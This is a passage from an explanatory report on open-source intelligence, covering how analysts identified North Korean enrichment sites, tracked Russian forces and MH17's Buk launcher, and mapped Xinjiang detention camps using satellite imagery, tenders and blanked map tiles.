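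A full-size plant should also receive or send 40 to 60 cylinders a year of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Commercial satellites could easily miss these shipments, but governments with better coverage had told a UN panel that they hadn't seen any either. This is reasonable evidence against enrichment, although its strength depends on how closely those governments were watching, which they did not disclose. Heinonen acknowledged that only an inspection could settle the question.

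### North Korea's own photographs

In early 2024, builders added an annex along the back of the Kangson hall. NK News' *North Korea expanding suspected uranium enrichment site, satellite imagery shows* suggested the annex could make room for more centrifuges. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea’s Kangson Facility* (2024) disagreed because partitions divided the floor into spaces that looked suitable only for storage, workshops or offices.

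That September, state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. Satellites had photographed the annex during construction, so analysts could compare its layout with the room in the pictures. Sam Lair, a colleague of Lewis, found that the outlines of the outer wall in one photograph matched the new construction, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Jacob Bogle, an independent imagery analyst, matched the beams and columns. Few factories have the same arrangement of walls and columns, so a match like this is much better evidence than a warm roof, which is common.

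Other specialists were not convinced. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) counted about 70 centrifuges in a row, four rows in a section and six sections in the main room, or 1,680 in all, and gave Yongbyon as a possible location. Hecker and Carlin thought the room was almost certainly somewhere else but took no position on Kangson. Heinonen still doubted that anyone would put centrifuges beneath offices and suggested that Kim had visited a third plant, according to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*.

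The argument about floors became much weaker in June 2026, when photographs of Kim's visit to another new plant showed cascades on both floors of a two-story building. North Korea may not have been able to build this way in the early 2000s, when experts told Albright that a country building its first plant would struggle to fill two floors.

The IAEA has also become more definite. By June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, was referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant." In August 2026 the agency reported signs that enrichment had begun that January in the annex, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026). If so, 38 North's reading of the partitions was wrong. The agency still hasn't been inside, but the matching photographs and its own reports make it very likely that Kangson enriches uranium today. They are much weaker evidence of how the main hall was used in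 its first 15 years. Albright had raised the possibility that North Korea built the hall for another purpose and converted it later, in which case Heinonen could have been partly right.

### Yongbyon and Kusong up to 2026

The plant that Kim visited in June 2026 was probably a new building at Yongbyon, which analysts had identified a year earlier by its resemblance to Kangson. Construction started in mid-December 2024 and the exterior was largely complete by early June 2025, according to Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, measured a central hall about 95 meters long in an image from April 2025. The older halls at Yongbyon and the original ones at Kahuta in Pakistan are 93 meters long. Kahuta's director, A. Q. Khan, had helped North Korea start its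 enrichment program, and North Korean builders seem to have copied Pakistani designs closely, so the length of the hall was a far more specific clue than a wall or a monument.

After Kim's visit, the IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). This also strengthens the case that Kangson is an enrichment plant. The building was chosen for its similarity to Kangson, and it would have been less likely to hold centrifuges if Kangson's layout were simply that of a machine workshop.

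Estimates of the new plant's output vary widely, even though analysts agree on the number of cascades:

| Estimate | Cascades | Centrifuges | Centrifuges per cascade | Weapons-usable uranium per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Lair, middle scenario, June 2025 | 28 | 4,592 | 164 | 85 kg |
| VERTIC, June 2026 | 28 | About 9,184 | 328 | About 160 kg |
| Experts cited by 38 North, July 2026 | 28 | About 4,600 | About 164 | 100 to 200 kg |

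Lewis and Lair made their estimate before the photographs appeared. The estimate by VERTIC, a London organization that studies treaty verification, appears in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The last row comes from 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), which combines one expert's count of centrifuges with another's estimate of output. One of the two counts published after the visit is double the other because it is based on twice as many centrifuges in each cascade.

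VERTIC estimates North Korea's capacity at about 375 kilograms a year. That would be enough for 15 weapons a year at the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms per weapon, if every plant ran at full capacity and made only weapons-grade uranium. The performance of each centrifuge is also very uncertain. Hecker and Carlin warn that estimates for the original centrifuges assume rotors made of a special high-strength steel. If North Korea had to use aluminum, those estimates are too high by a factor of four.

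Plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons, is easier to follow. North Korea makes it in reactors and separates it from used fuel, both at Yongbyon. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimated, from steam at the separation plant and the reactor's history, that a recent separation campaign had yielded four to six kilograms. In April 2026 Grossi reported a rapid increase in operations at the main reactor and more activity at the separation plant, according to Euronews (2026).

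Outside analysts sometimes report changes before the IAEA does. In September 2026 NK Pro, the subscription service of NK News, reported work on Yongbyon's older enrichment plant, which Grossi confirmed in November (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). The work was an extension that began in mid-September and was complete on the outside by late October. When construction is this fast, analysts may have only a few weeks to photograph the interior layout before a roof covers it.

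The evidence for a site at Kusong, in the northwest, is much weaker. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, named it as an enrichment site in March 2026 and attributed this to the IAEA, apparently by mistake. 38 North's *New Fabrication Buildings at Kusong Facility* (2026) found only one earlier open-source report linking Kusong to enrichment, a 2016 report by Albright about an underground centrifuge development plant that reportedly operated in the 1990s and early 2000s. Officials had suggested to Albright that the site was an aircraft factory partly built into a hillside. Satellite images show military jets and new factory halls there, but they can't show whether the hill contains centrifuges. Chung had said in September 2025 that North Korea had four enrichment plants, but the public evidence for a fourth location is much weaker than the evidence for Yongbyon and Kangson.

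### Missile bases and the "deception" dispute

Missile bases present a similar problem, since the missiles are usually under a mountain. In November 2018, Beyond Parallel's *Undeclared North Korea* located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared missile operating bases. The researchers began with Sakkanmol, 135 kilometers northwest of Seoul. Images showed the entrances to seven underground facilities there, according to Robert Delaney of the South China Morning Post. CSIS judged that the base housed a unit with short-range missiles but could accommodate longer-range ones. Tunnel entrances, roads and support buildings can be strong evidence that a site is a missile base, but, as with China's silos, they don't show how many missiles it holds.

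The report came out five months after Kim met President Trump in Singapore and committed to work toward denuclearization. The New York Times wrote that the bases suggested a "great deception." South Korea's presidential office attacked that coverage, dismissed the findings as "nothing new," and pointed out that North Korea had never promised to dismantle Sakkanmol, according to NK News' *"Nothing new" in Monday’s CSIS report on North Korean missile bases*.

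South Korea was right that North Korea broke no promise to Trump by keeping quiet about the bases, since no agreement required it to declare them. UN Security Council resolutions did prohibit its ballistic missile program, but violating a public ban is different from deceiving a negotiating partner. Hiding a base in a tunnel is denial, a form of concealment that nearly every country with missiles practices to some extent. The word "undeclared" was accurate, but it could easily lead readers to think that North Korea had filed a false declaration.

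A better argument for calling North Korea's conduct misleading was that it had been dismantling its Sohae satellite launch site, which attracted a lot of media attention, while the operational missile bases kept working. Beyond Parallel argued that this attention obscured the threat from the bases. The dismantling was real, however, and Kim may not have intended it as a distraction.

CSIS's more lasting point was that any final disarmament deal would have to cover the bases, because a deal limited to famous sites would leave most of them untouched. Beyond Parallel's *Changes at North Korean Missile Operating Bases* later found construction at many of them over five years. In August 2025, its *Sinpung-dong Missile Operating Base* described another that was not known to have come up in any talks with the United States. The base is about 27 kilometers from China and probably has six to nine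 intercontinental missiles, according to the summary in Army Recognition's *Could a secret North Korean military base near China hide the nuclear missiles that threaten the United States*.

### The textile factory at al-Hasakah

Resemblance to a known plant, which helped analysts studying Yongbyon, had earlier misled the IAEA in Syria. From 2009, its experts thought aerial photographs of a complex at al-Hasakah, in the northeast, resembled plans for a centrifuge plant that Libya had intended to build with foreign help. The suspicion became public in 2011, about a decade after Libya's plans. The complex was openly labeled a textile factory, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011).

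There were good reasons to suspect Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir Ezzor that American officials identified as a secret reactor. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*, inspectors confirmed in 2026 that Syria had been building an undeclared reactor there and also had an undeclared fuel plant and fuel store. Syria's record made a secret enrichment plant more plausible, but it did not make any particular large building a likely candidate. Lewis (2011) asked what had drawn attention to this building. Lewis thought an incriminating import would have mattered, but that the suspicion was excessive if this was just a big building in Syria.

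In a later post, Lewis proposed checking whether the construction dates fitted the textile company's history and whether the building had signatures of some other purpose. One reader had offered the company's website as evidence that it was genuine. The site was registered in 2007, but one search gave the month as January and another as December. If December was correct, Syria could have created the site as a cover story after the Israeli attack. The Washington Institute suggested checking the thickness of the concrete floor, which would have required a visit.

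Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter for the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, settled the matter by finding the project's chief engineer, an East German named Grobe who had worked on the factory in the early 1980s. In Krüger's account for Arms Control Wonk (2011), Grobe described combining machinery from the West German company Hergeth with spinning spindles from the East German manufacturer Textima. Grobe went back in 1991 and found the factory running poorly, but still spinning cotton and polyester. Lewis then obtained a Landsat image from May 1984 to check the dates.

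A visit in 1991 couldn't rule out a later conversion. But the suspicion was based on the building's layout, and builders in the early 1980s couldn't have copied a Libyan project from around 2000. Grobe also named suppliers, which other researchers could check. The factory had air conditioning from a company in Düsseldorf, so cooling units, which analysts did not see at Kangson, would not have distinguished this textile mill from an enrichment plant.

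### How much a shared signature is worth: an illustrative example

Bayes' rule shows how far a signature should change an analyst's mind. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the signature = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of enrichment plants that have the signature divided by the share of ordinary factories that have it. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Kangson or al-Hasakah.

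Suppose an analyst is looking at 100 large walled factories and knows that exactly one enriches uranium. The enrichment plant has a warm roof, but so do 33 of the other 99. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (33/99) = 3, so the odds that any warm-roofed factory is the enrichment plant rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3 percent. If the analyst instead finds a hall with a distinctive length and column layout that only one of the 99 ordinary factories shares, the likelihood ratio is 99 and the probability rises to 50 percent.

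| Probability before | After a common signature (ratio 3) | After a rare signature (ratio 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (one of 100 factories) | 3% | 50% |
| 50% (a credible tip about this building) | 75% | 99% |

When a site's signature is common, an analyst's confidence in the identification has to come mostly from the tip, so an analyst who overrates the tip will overrate the identification by nearly as much.

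Adding more common signatures helps only if they are independent. Four independent signatures, each with a ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 81 and raise the probability from 1 percent to 45 percent. But a wall, staff housing, a monument and a warm roof often occur together at important factories. If the same 33 ordinary factories have all four, the probability is still only 3 percent.

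## Russian forces around Ukraine, 2021–22, and later operations that stayed hidden

Troops can leave a site overnight, while silos and enrichment plants stay in place and can still be found months later. Researchers who follow troops therefore rely heavily on people along the route who film what passes, and use satellite imagery to check their reports. Russia's war in eastern Ukraine gave them years of practice before the much larger build-up of 2021.

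### Soldiers' photographs and flight MH17

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then backed armed separatists in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, but denied that its own troops were fighting there. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov dismissed satellite images of Russian troop movements as "just images from computer games." President Vladimir Putin repeated the denial in April 2015.

The Atlantic Council's *Hiding in plain sight* (2015), written with Bellingcat's online investigators, placed Bato Dambayev, a serving soldier in a Siberian infantry brigade, in Ukraine using pictures from his own social media page. He had posed with a husky puppy at a Russian camp 46 kilometers from the border, where other soldiers photographed themselves with the same litter. In February 2015 he posted a new profile picture, and the investigators matched its background to a checkpoint outside Vuhlehirsk,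 a Ukrainian town near the site of a major battle that month. Dambayev deleted the picture, but other users had already saved copies. Simon Ostrovsky, a VICE News reporter, later retraced Dambayev's journey and contacted him, according to MPR News' *Snapshot sleuthing confirms Russian military presence in Ukraine* (2015).

The investigators matched landmarks because few online pictures carry an automatic location tag, and those tags can be wrong. The tag on one soldier's photograph placed it in Ukraine, but he had taken it in Russia, facing a camp about two kilometers from the border.

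Putin acknowledged that Russian volunteers had gone to Ukraine, so a single soldier's photograph left some room for denial. Heavy weapons were harder to explain, because volunteers don't normally supply their own. Someone filmed a self-propelled howitzer in the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don in July 2014, and a news crew filmed what appeared to be the same one in Ukraine that September, with the same white blotch on its turret and hand-painted rail marking.

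The best-known case began on July 17, 2014, when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014), Bellingcat traced a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft missile launcher, through separatist territory that day by geolocating photographs and videos and using shadows to estimate when some were taken. Local people had also posted about the convoy before the crash, so nobody could have invented those sightings in response to it. A video from the following morning showed the launcher with at least one missile missing. Russia's Defense Ministry cited a billboard in the video to claim that the town was under Ukrainian control, but Bellingcat found that the billboard was in separatist-held Luhansk.

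To learn where the launcher came from, Bellingcat collected 16 videos of a convoy that left Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, in Kursk, in June 2014. One launcher, which appeared in eight of the videos, had the same markings in the same positions as the launcher seen in Ukraine, including a stray white mark. Bellingcat also compared the dents along the side skirt, the panel above the tracks, because these differ from one vehicle to the next. The outlines matched except in one spot. Bellingcat argued that damage sticking outward there would distort the outline in the picture from Ukraine, which was taken at an angle. Explaining a mismatch after finding it is risky, but this explanation could be checked, and two of the Russian videos did show damage sticking out at that spot.

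Police and prosecutors from five countries reached the same conclusion three and a half years later, after comparing many launchers themselves. In the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Update investigation JIT MH17* (2018), they acknowledged that Bellingcat had reached it first but said that their own evidence had to stand up in court. In November 2022, the District Court of The Hague convicted three separatist commanders of murder. According to its *Summary of the day in court* (2022), the judges relied on photographs and videos, as well as intercepted calls, phone-mast data, a protected witness and missile fragments. They could not establish why the launcher's crew had fired at that aircraft, though the crew seemed to have mistaken it for a military one.

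Russia never accepted these findings. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths and for the further suffering its continued denials caused the families, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

### The phone law of 2019

Russia tried to stop its soldiers from producing more evidence. More than 400 of the 450 members of its lower house voted in February 2019 to ban smartphones for soldiers on duty, according to the BBC's *Russia bans smartphones for soldiers over social media fears*. The law, which took effect on March 17, prohibited soldiers from carrying devices with cameras and internet access and from posting about their service. Violators faced up to 30 days in military detention. Officials wrote that the campaign in Syria had prompted the law. Investigators had found Russian soldiers there,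 partly through the soldiers' own photographs, before Moscow announced its involvement.

Enforcement was uneven. Meduza's *How and why the Russian military puts soldiers in jail* (2019) found dozens of court decisions within five months, typically jailing soldiers for 5 to 15 days, but also reported that many soldiers still carried smartphones with permission. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Last call* (2024), a Russian officer said that commanders rarely had anyone locked up and just confiscated the phones. Russia passed another law on soldiers' phones in 2024.

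The 2019 law also applied only to military personnel, so civilians could still film trains loaded with tanks, and in 2021 many did so while waiting at railway crossings.

### Spring 2021

In late March and April 2021, the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, noticed TikTok videos of military convoys around Voronezh, in southwestern Russia. Codes on the number plates showed that many of the vehicles came from the Central Military District, hundreds or thousands of kilometers away. The team used a commercial railcar-tracking website to find the stations where the vehicles had been unloaded. On the Russian social network VKontakte, one resident complained about convoys passing through a village, and another posted pictures of tents and a field kitchen. The team couldn't geolocate the camp but suspected it was at the nearby Pogonovo training ground.

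Satellite images soon confirmed the suspicion. Residents' posts had already narrowed the search to the Pogonovo training ground, whereas the later search that found the Yumen silos had to cover a whole desert. Aric Toler of Bellingcat found tents at Pogonovo in Planet's images, and Christiaan Triebert of The New York Times published a sharper Maxar image with hundreds of vehicles. Investigators also followed troops to Crimea. *Online videos and satellite imagery show Russian military equipment arrival in Crimea* (2021), from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, described two rows of tents and vehicles, each about 500 meters long, at one site there.

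The deployment was the largest near Ukraine since 2015. The Conflict Intelligence Team thought the Voronezh camp looked more offensive than defensive because the region borders land that Kyiv controlled rather than the separatist areas, but it did not consider an invasion certain. CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine’s Border* (2021) found that the units at Pogonovo were ready to move but would need fresh supplies every one or two days in combat, and that there was too little logistical support for a long campaign.

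On April 22, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu ordered the troops back to their bases. The 41st Army, from Siberia, left its equipment at Pogonovo, officially for an exercise in September.

### Yelnya and the trains

The equipment never returned to its home bases. Free Sentinel-1 radar images showed the vehicle park at Pogonovo emptying during October. On October 31 The Washington Post reported a new concentration of Russian troops, citing US officials and Western analysts. The next day Triebert and other journalists published satellite images of a vehicle camp at Yelnya, about 250 kilometers from Ukraine. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2021) obtained railcar data for three trains apparently heading there, one of which had left a station near Pogonovo. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the movement of Russian forces inside Russia an internal matter, according to Ukrinform's *Kremlin says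 reports on movement of forces near Ukraine border*.

CSIS's *Moscow’s Continuing Ukrainian Buildup* pointed out in November that this time there was no exercise to explain the deployment. DFRLab's *How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border* (2021) found the movements more covert than in spring and called its list of sites a snapshot. Some of the train movements made little sense to outsiders. For example, one group of infantry vehicles went to Valuyki, about 15 kilometers from the border, and seemed to return a few days later.

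Most of these sightings were of vehicles. The Conflict Intelligence Team had warned in November that vehicles took weeks to move from Siberia but their crews could follow within days. Russia had therefore already finished the slow part of a deployment, and the sign to watch for was the arrival of troops.

Satellite images of Yelnya in late January 2022 showed that snow had melted on the tents and that the ground around them had turned to mud. The defense-intelligence firm Janes took this as evidence that troops had moved in. Clouds then hid the camp from optical satellites. Sentinel-1's radar images were too coarse to show individual vehicles, but they showed the camp emptying between January 23 and February 11.

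An anonymous analyst known as @danspiun told The Economist how online investigators had tracked the equipment. They geolocated a TikTok video to Novozybkov station, about 35 kilometers from Ukraine. A second video from the same station showed a train with an eight-digit number, which a rail-tracking website traced back to Yelnya. The Economist's *Russia’s military build-up enters a more dangerous phase* put the total force around Ukraine in mid-February at about 100 battalion groups of 1,000 or so troops each.

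### The withdrawal that observers checked

On February 15, 2022, Russia's Defense Ministry announced that some units had finished their exercises and were going home, and published videos of tanks being loaded onto trains. Open-source investigators disputed the claim the same day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Ministry of Defense reports partial troop withdrawal. OSINT experts disagree* (2022).

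Janes (2022) checked the videos against social media and satellite images. Some videos showed trains carrying equipment out of Crimea over the Kerch bridge. Footage from Kursk was inconclusive because some clips showed tanks driving to the station and others showed them returning to camp. Elsewhere, Janes found that troops had left their camps for positions much closer to Ukraine, including sites less than 30 kilometers from the border near Belgorod. A camp at Rechitsa in Belarus was almost empty by February 14.

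An empty camp looks the same whether the troops have gone home or to the front, so the claim of a withdrawal could be tested only by finding where they went. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) said it was unclear where the equipment from Yelnya and a Belarusian airfield had gone. Maxar's images showed that some equipment had left while more had arrived. The evidence contradicted a general withdrawal, but it didn't show that every train in the ministry's videos was fake.

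The War Zone's *Bridge Appears In Chernobyl Exclusion Zone* (2022) used Planet's frequent satellite images to establish that a bridge over the Pripyat River in Belarus, about six kilometers from Ukraine, had gone up between February 14 and 15. Those images were too coarse to reveal the type of bridge, but a sharper Maxar image showed that it was a military pontoon bridge.

### The traffic jam near Belgorod

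On February 22, Steven De La Fuente, a graduate student working at the James Martin Center, spotted a Russian armored unit near Belgorod in a radar image from Capella Space. The vehicles were lined up beside a highway, and the troops were not setting up camp. His colleague Tricia White followed a tip to a TikTok video of the same unit. *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* (White, 2022) describes how another student, John Ford, then checked Google Maps to see whether the army was disrupting traffic. Shortly after 5 p.m. in California on February 23, about 3 a.m. in Ukraine, he found a traffic jam exactly where the unit had been.

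The students hesitated, but Jeffrey Lewis, who led the team, tweeted that someone was on the move. The traffic jam moved toward the border, and about an hour later Putin announced a "special military operation." Google estimates traffic from the movement of phones, and the phones probably belonged to civilians held up by the column. If so, even a perfectly enforced ban on soldiers' phones would not have hidden the column.

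"I think we were the first people to see the invasion," Lewis told Vice in *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. That is plausible for people outside government. An accident or roadworks could have caused the traffic jam, but the radar image from the day before made it meaningful. The jam also gave very little warning, since the troops were already moving.

### Seeing the forces and knowing the intention

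By mid-February 2022, analysts largely agreed on where the Russian forces were but disagreed about what Putin would do with them. More images might not have settled the question. The Conflict Intelligence Team had explained in April 2021 that if Russia wanted to put pressure on Kyiv and Washington, it would need to place its troops where they looked threatening. A convincing bluff would therefore look much like preparation for an attack.

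The likelihood ratio from the Kangson example shows why it is hard to tell a planned attack from a bluff. If, to use invented numbers, a leader who plans to attack always sends field hospitals and a leader who is bluffing sends them four times out of five, the ratio is only 1.25. If an attack and a bluff seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the hospitals would raise the probability of an attack from 50 to 56 percent.

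The support units were a stronger sign that Russia might attack. In spring 2021 CSIS had not seen enough logistics for a long campaign, but by February 2022 Russia had sent engineers and field hospitals to several regions around Ukraine. Rob Lee of King's College London told The Economist that hospitals appearing in different regions were "certainly abnormal." These preparations made a large attack feasible and would have been expensive for a bluff. The Economist still listed options ranging from support for the separatists in Donbas to an advance on Kyiv.

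Analysts also differed about what a rational leader would do. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of France's armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had thought the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine would lead Russia to choose another option. The French were right about the cost, but Putin apparently expected a quick victory. Skeptics also had a recent precedent for a bluff, because the spring deployment had ended without an invasion.

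### What secret intelligence added

US and British officials publicly predicted an invasion, and they drew on secret sources to do so.

| Question | Commercial images, posts and rail data | US and British disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Where were the forces? | Individual camps, often with the units identified | A map of sites, illustrated with commercial images |
| How large was the force? | Rough estimates from vehicles, tents and known units | A potential total of 175,000 troops |
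| Was the February withdrawal real? | Some units left, others moved closer | No meaningful pullback; up to 7,000 more troops |
| Was Russia preparing a pretext or a new government for Kyiv? | Almost nothing in advance | Alleged plans for both |
| Had Putin decided to invade? | No answer | President Biden said on February 18 that he was convinced of it |

The figure of 175,000 comes from *Potential for 175,000 Russian Forces Near Ukraine* (2021), a sheet prepared on December 3 by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. It combined commercial satellite images with an assessment of Russian planning. Nobody could have counted 175,000 troops in the images, because many had not yet arrived. Radio Svoboda reported what US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and British Defense Secretary Ben Wallace said about the withdrawal.

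Commercial images let Washington show part of its case without revealing what its own satellites could see. They also let journalists check that part, which mattered because many people remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. But the images could not confirm that Russia had decided to use its tanks. For that, the public had to trust officials who released very little of their evidence, though those officials turned out to be right about the invasion.

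The two kinds of source were not entirely separate. US officials had helped draw attention to the autumn build-up before the Yelnya images appeared, much as the name Kangson had led Lewis's team to a building. In spring 2021, by contrast, the Conflict Intelligence Team worked out the location of the Voronezh camp from residents' posts and rail data. *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, judged three months into the war that states still relied overwhelmingly on covert intelligence.

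### Kharkiv, Kursk and the bomber bases

Ukraine has surprised Russia on a large scale at least three times since 2022, although the visible build-up, and later a front line full of drones, encouraged the view that armies could no longer surprise each other. Satellite coverage has kept improving, and Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that commercial satellites could together photograph every place on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (2026). The satellite company Vantor can photograph a priority site 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. The article concludes that hiding military activity above ground has become much harder, but it also describes inflatable tanks, altered images and companies that delay releasing pictures.

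In the summer of 2022, Ukrainian officials talked openly about an offensive in the southern region of Kherson, and Russia moved some of its best troops there. The Kherson offensive was real, but on September 6 Ukraine also attacked in the northeastern Kharkiv region, where the Russian line was now thin, and retook more than 3,000 square kilometers within days. Some Russian military bloggers had noticed Ukrainian forces gathering there and warned about them. Russian commanders either didn't believe an attack was coming or couldn't reinforce the area in time.

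Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region on August 6, 2024, depended more on secrecy within the Ukrainian army. Few people knew the plan, many soldiers learned of it only shortly beforehand, and Kyiv did not tell Washington. The troops near the border could be explained by the need to defend the area against a possible Russian attack. Russian documents that Ukrainian soldiers later captured showed that local units had warned of an incursion months before it happened, and one had named the town of Sudzha as a likely target. Russia had seen signs of the Ukrainian forces but misjudged their intention, as many observers of Russia's own build-up had in 2022.

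For its drone attack of June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in wooden cabins on trucks, which civilian drivers took to places near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. From above, the trucks looked like ordinary freight, so an analyst would have had no reason to examine them closely even if a satellite had photographed them every few minutes.

Ukraine also benefited because less information about its forces was public. It made publishing its troops' positions a crime in March 2022, many open-source researchers chose not to post them, and satellite companies have limited some images of Ukraine during the war. Russian commanders still had military satellites and drones, but they had far fewer bystanders' TikTok videos to work with than the people tracking Russian forces had in 2021.

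Russia had parked the bombers in the open for years, where anyone could count them in commercial images. It also painted silhouettes of bombers on airfields to confuse observers. After the attack, Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Commercial images showed roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged, although lighter damage would be easy to miss in them.

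## The detention camps in Xinjiang

Civilians' videos gave researchers much of their evidence about Russian forces, but in Xinjiang anyone who helped an investigator risked being sent to a camp. Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China nearly four times the size of California, is home to about 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2017 the authorities began holding large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other minorities, many without trial, in what official documents called "transformation through education" centers. Police repeatedly detained foreign reporters who tried to see the camps.

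Researchers established that there was a network of camps by combining sources that were each incomplete. Former detainees could usually describe only the places where they had been held. Construction tenders showed what officials planned to build, and satellite images showed walls but not who was behind them.

### Tenders, budgets and job notices

Adrian Zenz, a social scientist working in Germany, searched Chinese government websites for traces of the camps. His *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (2018) lists 73 government bids for building or equipping re-education facilities, worth 682 million yuan (about $108 million). Nearly all dated from March 2017 or later, when reports of mass detention began. Many called for outer walls, barbed wire, watchtowers and rooms for armed police. One required cameras that left "no dead angles." Some facilities with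 these features were labeled vocational schools.

Job advertisements and budget figures also pointed to the camps. The city of Karamay advertised 110 jobs in re-education centers and 248 for police officers. Notices for "training center" staff often listed army or police experience as preferred and did not require a teaching background. Akto County reported spending 9.6 percent of its 2017 budget on security projects, including re-education centers.

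Tenders show only plans, but these came from the government itself, and local officials had no reason to invent watchtowers when asking for bids.

### Matching tenders to images

Shawn Zhang, a Chinese law student in Canada, was skeptical when he first read about the camps, according to Radio Free Asia's *Growing Evidence Forced China to Acknowledge Xinjiang Political 'Re-education Camps'*. He looked for tenders that gave an address and then examined the site on Google Earth. Tenders often listed each building's floor area, so he could also check the size of the buildings in the image.

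In ChinaFile's *What Satellite Images Can Show Us about Re-education Camps in Xinjiang*, Zhang explained how he told camps from other compounds. Schools usually have just a metal fence around the grounds, while camps have solid outer walls and razor wire around the buildings inside. Prisons have stronger walls with extra layers of wire on both sides. Police detention centers look much the same all over China. Older images also helped by showing that the inner wire at many vocational schools had appeared only in the previous two or three years.

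Zhang located dozens of sites, according to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. He was about 90 percent sure of most of those he published. Converted buildings were much harder to find. Documents from Makit County mentioned one new camp and five converted buildings, but Zhang could find only the new camp.

In 2018, *Mapping China's re-education camps* built on both men's work. Its publisher, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), is a think tank partly funded by Western governments. The report included a site only if the evidence ruled out a prison, a drug rehabilitation center or a genuine vocational school, which left 28 camps with 2.7 million square meters of floor space. Censors were already deleting tenders, so ASPI saved copies in the Internet Archive.

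ASPI reported that the 28 camps had grown by 465 percent since early 2016, but this may be an overstatement. Its table of evidence lists a camp in Shufu County as having grown by 649 percent, from 8,750 to 56,750 square meters. The final size was 649 percent of the original, so the camp grew by 549 percent. If ASPI calculated the total the same way, the 28 camps grew by 365 percent.

### The blank tiles on Baidu's maps

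By mid-2018 Zenz's work suggested that there were about 1,200 camps, but researchers had found only a few dozen. Alison Killing, an architect, set out to find the rest with the reporter Megha Rajagopalan and the programmer Christo Buschek. Killing, in *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers*, recalls reading that Baidu, a Chinese map service, had crudely painted factories out of its street-level pictures. If Baidu hid factories, it might hide camps as well. BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) describes how the search worked:

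1. Killing looked up a known camp on Baidu's satellite map. At one zoom level, a plain light gray tile covered it. Baidu's usual tile for missing images was darker and had a watermark, so this was not a loading error.
2. The team tried six known camps and found blank tiles over five of them.
3. It then mapped the blank tiles across Xinjiang and found 5 million. They also covered military bases, power plants, mines and solar farms.
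4. A camp needs building materials, electricity and staff, so the team kept only the tiles near towns and major roads. About 50,000 locations remained.
5. Killing checked 10,000 of these in a week, comparing them with images from Google Earth, Sentinel and Planet. She looked for high walls, guard towers and barbed-wire pens in courtyards.
6. The first 10,000 revealed a pattern. Most counties had an old detention center in town and a new compound on the outskirts, often in an industrial estate. Where a county seemed to have no new compound, the team kept looking. Planet photographed some places that had no sharp public image more recent than 2006.

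The blank tiles helped the team because they covered only certain places, and other companies' images showed what was there. If Baidu had blurred all of Xinjiang, its map would not have revealed any camp locations. Zhang had foreseen this problem. When someone asked whether China would blank out the camps, he replied that doing so would "leak all locations" and that the government wouldn't be so stupid, according to a tweet quoted by China Digital Times. Hiding a site can therefore help analysts identify it, as it did with the domes over China's missile silos.

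Blank tiles were weak evidence of a camp, though, because most of them hid something else. The team could use them to decide where to look, but not to identify what was there. Baidu also left city centers unmasked, so the method would have missed camps in converted downtown buildings. Baidu never explained who had chosen which tiles to blank.

The team listed 428 sites. It believed that 315 were in use for the detention campaign, of which 268 were new camp or prison compounds and 47 were older pretrial detention centers. Another 39 had probably closed, 11 had definitely closed, and 63 were prisons from before the campaign. BuzzFeed News' *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims* acknowledged that the evidence for 176 of the 268 new compounds came from satellite images alone.

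### Camp or prison

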